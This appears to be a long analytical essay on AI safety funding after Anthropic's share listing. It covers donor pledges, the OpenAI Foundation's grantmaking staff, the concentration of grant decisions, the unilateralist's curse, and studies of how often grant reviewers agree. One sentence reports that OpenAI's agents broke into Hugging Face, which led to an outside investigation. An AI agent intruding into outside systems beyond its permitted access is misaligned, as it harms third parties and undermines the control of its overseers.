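Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. At the listing price, the same pledged shares were worth $112 billion. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

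It is also unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety. The company's own commitments include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco. None of the three is mainly for preventing catastrophes. At least one co-founder plans to give to a government savings scheme for children, according to the US Treasury secretary.

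### The OpenAI Foundation's small team

The OpenAI Foundation holds shares in OpenAI and rights to more. If it gave away 1% of their value each year, it would spend $1.67 billion, nearly as much as Manifund's 2026 forecast for the whole AI safety field. It gave $41 million in 2025, none of it to AI safety by Manifund's count. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, the foundation then approved $1 billion of grants in about eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

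AI safety gets only part of that. One programme works on curing diseases, and another supports community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that share $50 million, including arts organisations and local newsrooms.

The programme closest to AI safety is AI resilience, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba names four initial areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's impact on young people. Over the coming years, the foundation plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and curing diseases, but it has not said how it will divide the money. If Manifund's forecast of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 covers all four areas, the amount for making models safe could be much smaller.

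Manifund estimated that the OpenAI Foundation had three full-time equivalent staff on AI safety, or one for every $83 million. In August 2026 the foundation described its whole team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations to build the systems for making grants on this scale. Its advertisement *Program Officer, AI Resources* is for at least two programme officers on a team that provides AI resources and is directed by Lennart Heim.

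For now, Heim will also supervise the "founding grantmaker" for model safety. The foundation's advertisement for that job, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, describes someone who finds projects, recruits founders, investigates grants and recommends them to the board. The board therefore makes the final decision, whereas at Coefficient two employees can decide on a typical grant. But a board that receives hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of recommendations from a few specialists may approve nearly all of them, in which case the specialists would effectively be choosing the grants.

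The foundation gives researchers another possible source of funding, though they may have to wait to be contacted rather than apply. But it is recruiting from the same small pool of grantmakers as other funders. Granted AI notes that Jacob Trefethen, who runs the foundation's life sciences programme, came from Coefficient. If the model safety job also goes to someone from Coefficient, the foundation may favour the same kinds of work that Coefficient does.

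### Who wants to advise Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. About half take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff.

Several organisations are positioned to advise these donors or handle their money:

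- Coefficient already advises more than 20 donors on AI safety. Berger said in July that it "might grow a lot", but he doesn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.
- Longview specialises in donors who are rich enough to give over $1 million a year.
- Lightcone Commons welcomes anyone giving away at least $100,000 in 2026, and Mowshowitz pitched it specifically to people who can sell shares when AI companies list.
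- Daffy, which partners with Anthropic, provides *donor-advised funds*. These are charitable accounts that give donors a tax deduction at once and let them choose the recipients later.

A donor-advised fund solves the tax problem, but donors still have to decide who should get the money. The law doesn't require any annual payout, so a busy engineer can put shares in an account and leave them there for years. Daffy's chief executive expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did. The historian Benjamin Soskis also sees more urgency among AI donors, but he thinks few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe".

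The advisers have a few months to prepare, because most shareholders must wait up to 180 days from the listing before they can sell, and the co-founders must wait up to a year to sell some of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund may not need an outside adviser. Anthropic owns it outright and has promised to publish more about its governance.

The employees and the co-founders will probably get advice in different ways. If $21 billion of pledges came from half the current staff, the average would be about $8 million each, though the real amounts must be very unequal. An employee who spent 5% of that on advice, the standard fee at Lightcone Commons, would spend $400,000, which is less than two years' salary for one OpenAI Foundation programme officer at the lower end of the advertised range. If employees also choose where the company's match goes, the average rises to about $26 million, and 5% would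 pay for one grantmaker for four to six years. Either way, most employees will need to share an adviser. A co-founder with $17 billion to give away could hire a staff larger than Coefficient's.

### Three ways the new money could go

Suppose 2,000 new donors each give $1 million a year to AI safety, on top of Manifund's forecasts for 2026. Together they would give $2 billion a year, about 3% of the employees' pledges and match. In the table, each adviser counts as one decider.

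| Who chooses the new grants | Effective number of donors | Effective number of deciders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (2026 forecasts) | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Coefficient | 12 | 1.6 |
| Coefficient, Longview and Lightcone Commons, a third each | 12 | 3.6 |
| Twenty new teams with $100 million each | 12 | 11 |

The donors are the same in the last three rows. If they all followed Coefficient, its staff would guide 78% of the field's money, up from 54%. Dividing the money among three established advisers would raise the number of deciders only slightly above today's. Twenty new teams would raise it a lot, but they would need perhaps 40 to 60 grantmakers, and Hazell counted only 30 to 60 in the world in March.

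Mowshowitz fears something like the second row. He expects new donors by default to favour safe, easily explained projects, or to hand their money to "regranting organizations", by which he means organisations that give away other people's money, not the individual regrantors at Manifund. He thinks these organisations are bureaucratic and cautious, and that several of them will overlook the same strange or small project because their mistakes are correlated. He has a financial interest here, since he earns a fee on money that follows his advice at Lightcone Commons. But his worry applies even to good advisers, because a single blind spot does far more harm when an adviser directs $3 billion than when they direct $50 million.

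The opposing case, much of which Habryka makes himself, is that donors new to grantmaking will do worse alone. Applicants have a strong incentive to oversell, many of the best grants are small, and it is often hard to find out how much more money an organisation can use. Rich people who notice these problems tend to put a relative or an old friend in charge, and Habryka thinks their foundations rarely attract excellent evaluators. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, also warns that spending philanthropic money well is hard.

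Mowshowitz and Habryka agree with Coefficient that new donors need help, but disagree with it about who should provide that help and whether donors should be able to see several experts argue before choosing one.

Some Anthropic employees know more about alignment research than most grantmakers do, and Evan Hubinger's early grant to Timaeus suggests that they can use this knowledge to find projects early. The same knowledge is much less useful for judging a think tank in Brussels or a biosecurity campaign. An employee might sensibly choose technical grants without advice and consult advisers on the rest, which would add decision-makers in the area employees know best and leave policy grants with the existing advisers. Employees who all learned the subject at the same company may also make correlated mistakes.

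### Many donors and one share price

The donor base is less secure than the table above suggests, because two thousand people who hold Anthropic shares could all lose most of their money in the same week. Counting them as one donor reduces the effective number of donors from 12 to 2.9, the same as before they arrived.

An organisation can plan for losses when its donors' fortunes are independent. If ten donors each have a 10% chance of losing their fortunes, the organisation should expect to lose one donor and will almost never lose all ten. If all ten fortunes consist of the same shares, there is a 10% chance of losing all ten donors together. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the second is much more likely to close the organisation.

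Chen raised this problem in questions he wrote for an October 2026 strategy meeting and later published with comments from about five people. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had answered 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Nobody offered a method, so the estimate is only a rough sign that people close to this funding take a crash seriously.

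An 80% fall would cut the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion to $33 billion and the co-founders' pledges from $118 billion to $24 billion. Both sums would still be far larger than current AI safety budgets. The bigger danger is that donors would delay giving until the price recovered, or withdraw non-binding pledges, just after grantees had hired staff in expectation of the money. Anthropic's share price has already been unsteady, opening at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closing at $87.64 two trading days later.

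One commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled. That is plausible if stalled progress causes the crash. But shares could also collapse because a rival undercuts Anthropic or, as Chen suggests, because the government shuts it down in favour of a competitor. AI would then be as dangerous as before, and there would be less money to make it safe.

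Support from both OpenAI and Anthropic shareholders would protect a grantee if one company failed, but not if the whole industry collapsed. Older donors may also offer less protection than they seem to. Chen's suspicion about Tallinn and Moskovitz is one reason, and Pollard also describes Moskovitz as an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares and uses them for grants, its budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

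Unlike the FTX donors, Anthropic's shareholders will be able to sell their shares on an open market and diversify once restrictions on sales end. An adviser who persuades them to sell early, or to pay multi-year grants upfront, may do more to secure grantees' funding than one who finds a few more donors at the same company.

### Whether AI donors will pay for criticism of AI companies

People who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason not to fund its critics. If a campaign or a damning safety test lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $1.67 billion, more than it has approved in grants this year. This incentive could discourage applicants just as Good Ventures' limits did, even if nobody forbids anything.

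In the best-known case of AI money opposing regulation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. Brockman reportedly withdrew his support after a backlash (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). This was personal money, so it is weak evidence about the foundation's grants, but it shows that some people with AI fortunes will spend heavily against policies that many safety groups want.

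Anthropic, by contrast, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A sceptic could answer that a company can comfortably support rules it already expects to meet, and that funding a campaign for those rules is different from funding someone to investigate Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as operating independently of the company, although Granted AI points to their shared governance. The foundation plans to fund independent testing through its model safety programme, and in September it added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its board. Both steps are encouraging, but neither has yet been tested in a hard case. The foundation plans to give its safety grantees AI resources as well as money. If those resources come from OpenAI, a group testing OpenAI's models could depend on the company for its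 tools and on the foundation, the company's largest charitable shareholder, for its salaries.

Redwood Research is a partial counterexample. OpenAI brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood could do this work partly because it had received funding from Coefficient. Stan draws the gloomier lesson that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on their share prices. The case is also weak evidence of whether donors will support unwelcome scrutiny of their own company, since OpenAI invited the investigators and Coefficient's main donors had invested in Anthropic.

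Tallinn's giving is better evidence. If Chen is right about Tallinn's investments, Tallinn had something to lose from a halt to AI development, yet his money supplied the $1.6 million that MIRI, which wants such a halt, received in SFF's 2025 round. But Tallinn had left the choice to recommenders and had been worried about AI for many years. An engineer who still works at Anthropic, and would have to explain the grant to colleagues, might find it harder to make such a grant.

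Competition between the companies may help some critics. An Anthropic shareholder loses nothing by funding a group that exposes problems at OpenAI, and vice versa. A group that wants both companies to stop can't count on either set of shareholders, so it has the most to gain from donors who made their money elsewhere.

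## Evidence on how the number of deciders affects what gets funded

New donors could pay for twenty new grantmaking teams or let a single team choose all their grants. Whether twenty teams would fund a wider range of work than one depends on how often grantmakers misjudge projects and how often they misjudge the same ones.

People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and the arrangement of the judges affects how these errors add up. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a *polyarchy*, in which any one judge can approve a project, with a *hierarchy*, in which a project needs approval at every level. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, added committees, which approve a project once enough members agree.

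Suppose five judges each have a 30% chance of accepting a good project and a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. They all follow one adviser in the first row of the table and judge independently in the other rows.

| Who has to approve | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of the five | 83% | 23% |
| Any two | 47% | 2% |
| Any three | 16% | 0.1% |
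| All five | 0.2% | Almost none |

If any one judge can approve a project, most good projects get funded, but so do more than four times as many bad ones. Requiring two approvals funds more good projects and fewer bad ones than relying on the single adviser, because two independent people rarely make the same mistake.

AI safety funding combines two of these arrangements. A typical grant at Coefficient needs an investigator and an approver to agree, but an applicant needs only one funder. If five funders each required two independent approvals, 38% of good projects and 1% of bad ones would get funding from at least one. Two colleagues who share an office and a set of priorities aren't independent, so requiring a second approval probably has a smaller effect than this.

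More judging also takes more resources, which Sah and Stiglitz weigh against the gain in accuracy. An applicant who spends 20 hours on Coefficient's process would spend 100 hours applying to five funders with similar processes.

The 83% figure also holds only if the funders can pay for everything they approve. Out of 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones, the adviser approves about 35, of which 30 are good and 5 are bad. Five independent funders approve 106 between them and need three times as much money. If there is money for only 35 grants, each funder can make seven. If each chooses at random among the projects it likes, it will pick about six good ones, so the field still gets roughly 30 good grants and 5 bad ones. However, only 17 good projects have no chance of a grant under the five funders, compared with 70 under the adviser.

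Extra deciders widen the range of projects without lowering their average quality when money is scarce, but when it is plentiful they also add grants, including bad ones. AI safety is moving towards plentiful money, since forecast giving more than tripled in 2026 and large funders report that they lack staff more than money.

### When one optimist can do harm

Most bad grants waste only their own budget. A few, such as those for research that could help someone build a pathogen, can hurt people who had no say in them, and for these the 23% in the table is much more worrying. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each relies on their own estimate of whether the action is good. The most optimistic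 member then decides for the whole group, so the group acts too often. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

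P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In one of the paper's examples, an action has a true value of −1, and people's estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody is selfish or biased towards action. One person deciding alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies, such as sharing information or holding a vote. People who can't talk to each other can still ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In a version of the model where the true values of actions vary as much as people's errors do, someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, while each of four people should act only on an estimate above 1.

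Grantmakers can reason in the same way about a project that others have turned down. If good and bad projects are equally common, the probabilities in the table imply that a project one funder likes has an 86% chance of being good. That chance falls to 64% if four other funders independently rejected the project, but only to 82% if those four were all repeating one person's opinion. If they never looked at the project, it shouldn't fall at all. A funder who doesn't find out why the others passed will tend to give their rejections too much weight.

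A funder who always defers to earlier rejections also stops deciding independently. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the related objection that dissenters have often been right. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed, and that the bias towards action exists even if other pressures have usually held people back.

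The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can block a project. If a group won't start work until all five of its funders agree, it is in the bottom row of the table, where almost no projects are approved.

### How often expert reviewers disagree

All these figures depend on how independently people judge. Researchers have measured this for science funders, but nobody has done so for AI safety funders.

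In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of 25 applications and found no agreement on quality. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

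In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a member of the team explains that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses. An applicant could therefore gain from a second reviewer who saw the same faults but penalized them less.

According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, all the applications had eventually won funding, some immediately and others after revision, so the reviewers had the hard task of telling good proposals from excellent ones. But a larger experiment with 412 scientists and 48 NIH proposals also found low agreement, even though half of the proposals had failed to win funding.

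Results from other funders are less uniform. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of about 0.2 (1 would be perfect) in the sciences, the humanities and medicine. It also cites two studies that found much more agreement. One, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers of European research fellowships largely agreed even before they met. It attributes this partly to the high quality of the proposals. Quality can't be the full explanation, since the NIH reviewers were also reading strong proposals.

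Discussion among reviewers affects how deciders should be counted, because it can lead a panel to a shared view that other panels don't hold. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

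A panel that discusses everything is therefore closer to one decider than to ten. If AI safety teams behave the same way, adding a fifth colleague to an existing team helps a rejected applicant much less than adding a second team that deliberates separately.

Reviewers agree more about which proposals are weak than about which are strong. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. This fits the table's assumption that judges rarely accept bad projects and often miss good ones. But the result depends on the funding cut-off. Although reviewers' raw scores differed more for the poorer applications, a disagreement between "fair" and "deficient" doesn't affect who gets funded, because both ratings fall below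 the cut-off.

A second opinion would be less useful if the first reviewers were usually right. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that almost all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, the usual NIH funding cutoff, scores predicted success barely better than chance. A different panel would have funded different projects in that range, probably equally good ones.

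### How reviewers treat new ideas

Disagreement helps unusual projects only if some reviewers like them. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how reviewers react to new ideas in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

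Very novel proposals got lower scores, although a little novelty helped. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores would have moved them more than 30 places on average. The penalty for novelty was about as large. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more of the flaws in work they know well, and that reviewers misread ideas from outside the established approach. They can't rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

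Averaging more scores doesn't remove a bias that every judge shares. Letting any one judge approve a project helps somewhat more. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of funding a good conventional project but only a 10% chance of funding an equally good novel one. With five independent judges, the novel project has a 41% chance of being funded by at least one of them. That is about four times its chance with a single judge, but still only about half the conventional project's chance with the same five.

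Some of this should apply to AI safety. Grantmakers there also judge work whose value is very uncertain, so they probably disagree about strong proposals and may undervalue strange ones. But they work differently from NIH reviewers. They know who the applicants are, and many investigate for a month or more and can ask questions. They also talk to grantmakers at other funders. These differences should make them agree more, partly because they know more and partly because they hear the same secondhand information.

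AI safety grantmakers also change the projects they fund. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* explains that they may suggest a new hire, attach milestones to the second half of the money, or ask an applicant to expand one part of a plan and shrink another. Five funders might therefore turn one proposal into five different projects. The experiments with NIH reviewers couldn't measure this effect, because those reviewers could only score proposals as written. A single dominant funder may narrow the field partly through the changes it requests, even if it rejects nothing that another funder would have accepted.

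### Do researchers prefer to fund researchers?

Many independent deciders could still favour the same kind of work if they came from the same profession. In a June 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, published a census of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. The census relied on staff biographies and LinkedIn profiles.

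The census counted 15 people whose background was mainly in academic-style research, including policy research at think tanks. One person clearly had political advocacy experience, five might have had it, and ten had a little. Treating uncertain cases as fractions of a person, the director counted 19 researchers and 5 advocates, or almost four to one. He also estimated that the funders made about three research grants for every advocacy grant. He concluded that grantmakers favour work they understand and people they feel comfortable with.

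The ratio depends on how much weight the uncertain cases get, but no reasonable weighting makes the two groups equal. Counting all five possible advocates as full advocates, and none as researchers, lowers it to 2.2 to one. Some of those five were jobs that Longview hadn't yet filled. The count excludes SFF's anonymous recommenders.

It is much harder to show that staff backgrounds explain the grants. The director also estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate. A funder that hired at random from that field would have about the same ratio on its staff, even if background had no effect on grant decisions. The shortage of advocates among grantmakers could therefore be a result of the shortage in the field as well as a cause of it.

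Evidence from science funding also fits poorly with his explanation. Reviewers at the medical school were harder on proposals close to their own work. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that factors such as reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise had mostly small effects on how much they disagreed. But neither study compared researchers with lobbyists. The medical school also hid applicants' names, so its experiment couldn't test the effect of friendship, which is largely what worries the census director.

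First-hand experience doesn't always make a grantmaker more favourable to a type of work. For example, one LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP doubted that political advocacy was promising.

### Other reasons for the shortage of advocacy money

CAIP closed for lack of money after all five funders turned it down. Its director therefore had a strong reason to blame them, but he also published their rejection letters, which help test other explanations.

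Tax law also affects what gets funded. Donors to American charities known as 501(c)(3)s can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but these charities can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. If a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity in 2026, the gift costs them about $659,000 after tax. A lobbying group would have to do 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be as good a use of that donor's money. Private foundations can fund 501(c)(4)s only for nonpartisan work, and have to do extra paperwork.

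In its letter to CAIP, Open Philanthropy said it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups because of political sensitivities and their less favourable tax treatment. It also had doubts about CAIP's political skill and lobbying record.

One donor who closely follows advocacy groups that are ordinary charities reports that most of them are short of money too, and that SFF is one of the few large funders that likes such work. This suggests that tax law explains only part of the gap, because these groups should find money easily if tax were the main problem across the field. The donor favours advocacy, however, and offers no figures.

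Donors' limits are another possible cause. Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-centre advocacy would affect Open Philanthropy's recommendations, but not grants that Macroscopic or SFF make with other donors' money. In its letter, Longview told CAIP that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund.

The two letters count against a third explanation, that there are too few good advocacy projects. Open Philanthropy wrote that several advocacy organisations were doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them. A funder might say this to soften a rejection, but it seems unlikely to have been made up. A shortage of advocates may still be a problem in the longer run, because most AI safety training programmes prepare people for research. But a British lobbyist with five or six years of experience reported finding only one or two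 suitable AI safety jobs in up to a year of looking, which suggests there are too few paid posts for existing advocates.

CAIP's five rejections may not have been five independent judgements. One SFF recommender wrote that they were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". A donor who was asked to step in said he would hesitate to fund a group that every major funder had passed on. Such deference is a recommended response to the unilateralist's curse, but it works properly only if the earlier funders reached their views independently.

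Grantmakers have answered parts of the criticism. Several corrected factual errors before the director published. One warned that public complaints would make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Another defended vague criteria, arguing that groups would pursue any published target, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. An LTFF manager said his fund deliberately chose judges with different principles, so it had no common criteria to publish. None explained the mix of research and advocacy grants.

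The mix of staff may have changed since the census, which nobody seems to have repeated. Open Philanthropy had hired a political specialist in April 2025. The whole census covered about 31 people and posts, and by November 2026 Coefficient's AI grant teams alone had 43 staff.

The comparison with SFF shows why the existing evidence can't establish whether the number of deciders affects what gets funded. SFF seems friendlier to advocacy than the other funders, but any of three differences could be the reason: it has more people making decisions, a different main donor and, according to the census director, more political expertise than most other funders.

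### What the spread of research themes can reveal

Another approach is to check whether the work itself has become less varied as money and decisions have become concentrated. A dataset published on LessWrong in 2026 records 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as new organisations, important papers and grants, and sorts them into 18 research directions.

Philosophical and strategic work, including the mathematical theory of agents, fell from 67% of the events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. The philosophical and strategic share fell mainly because the total number of events grew from nine to roughly 90. The number of philosophical and strategic events changed little, from six in the first period to five or six in the last.

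The number of organisations also grew. The dataset has 24 new ones in 2024, more than in any other year, and many were tiny groups with a single speciality. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest private funder at the time, so a growing variety of organisations can coexist with a dominant funder. More independent funders might have produced still more variety, but the dataset can't show whether they would have.

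It also doesn't reliably show what grantmakers paid for. It lists 79 grants, whereas Coefficient's technical team made more than 200 in 2025 alone. By its count, interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, received only about $1 million in grants, while the number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The true grant figure must be higher, but AI companies and universities also pay for a lot of this research, so a topic can grow without any grantmaker choosing to fund it.

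Researchers also change topics for reasons unrelated to funding. Once large language models existed, many people who might have worked on abstract theory ran experiments on the models instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings, practically disappeared as a separate safety topic because companies adopted it as standard practice. Both changes would appear in a count of themes as shifts in the field's diversity, even if no funder had changed its behavior.

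### A comparison that could show cause

Someone could test whether professional background matters by repeating the medical school experiment with AI safety proposals, half for research and half for advocacy. Researchers and advocates would each score a random selection of the proposals without seeing the applicants' names. The existing funders employ too few advocates for this, so the organisers would have to recruit some from outside. Letting a second group of judges see the names would show how much personal connections matter.

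The effect of the number of deciders needs a different test. Suppose five funders pooled 200 new applications and split them randomly into two groups of 100. Each application in the first group would go to one funder, and each in the second would go to all five. The funders would record their decisions before talking to one another. With the acceptance rates used above, and equal numbers of good and bad projects, about 18 applications in the first group would be approved. In the second group, at least one funder would approve about 53 if the funders judged independently, and about 18 if they all made the same decisions. Comparing the topics of the approved projects would then show whether the extra funders had widened the range of work or had only approved more projects on the same topics.

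Funders might object that this is unfair to applicants who get only one reader. They could reduce the unfairness by passing those applications to the other four funders a month later, once everyone had recorded a decision. Lightcone Commons already imports applications from other funders and collects its evaluators' rankings, so it could run a version of this test more cheaply than anyone else.
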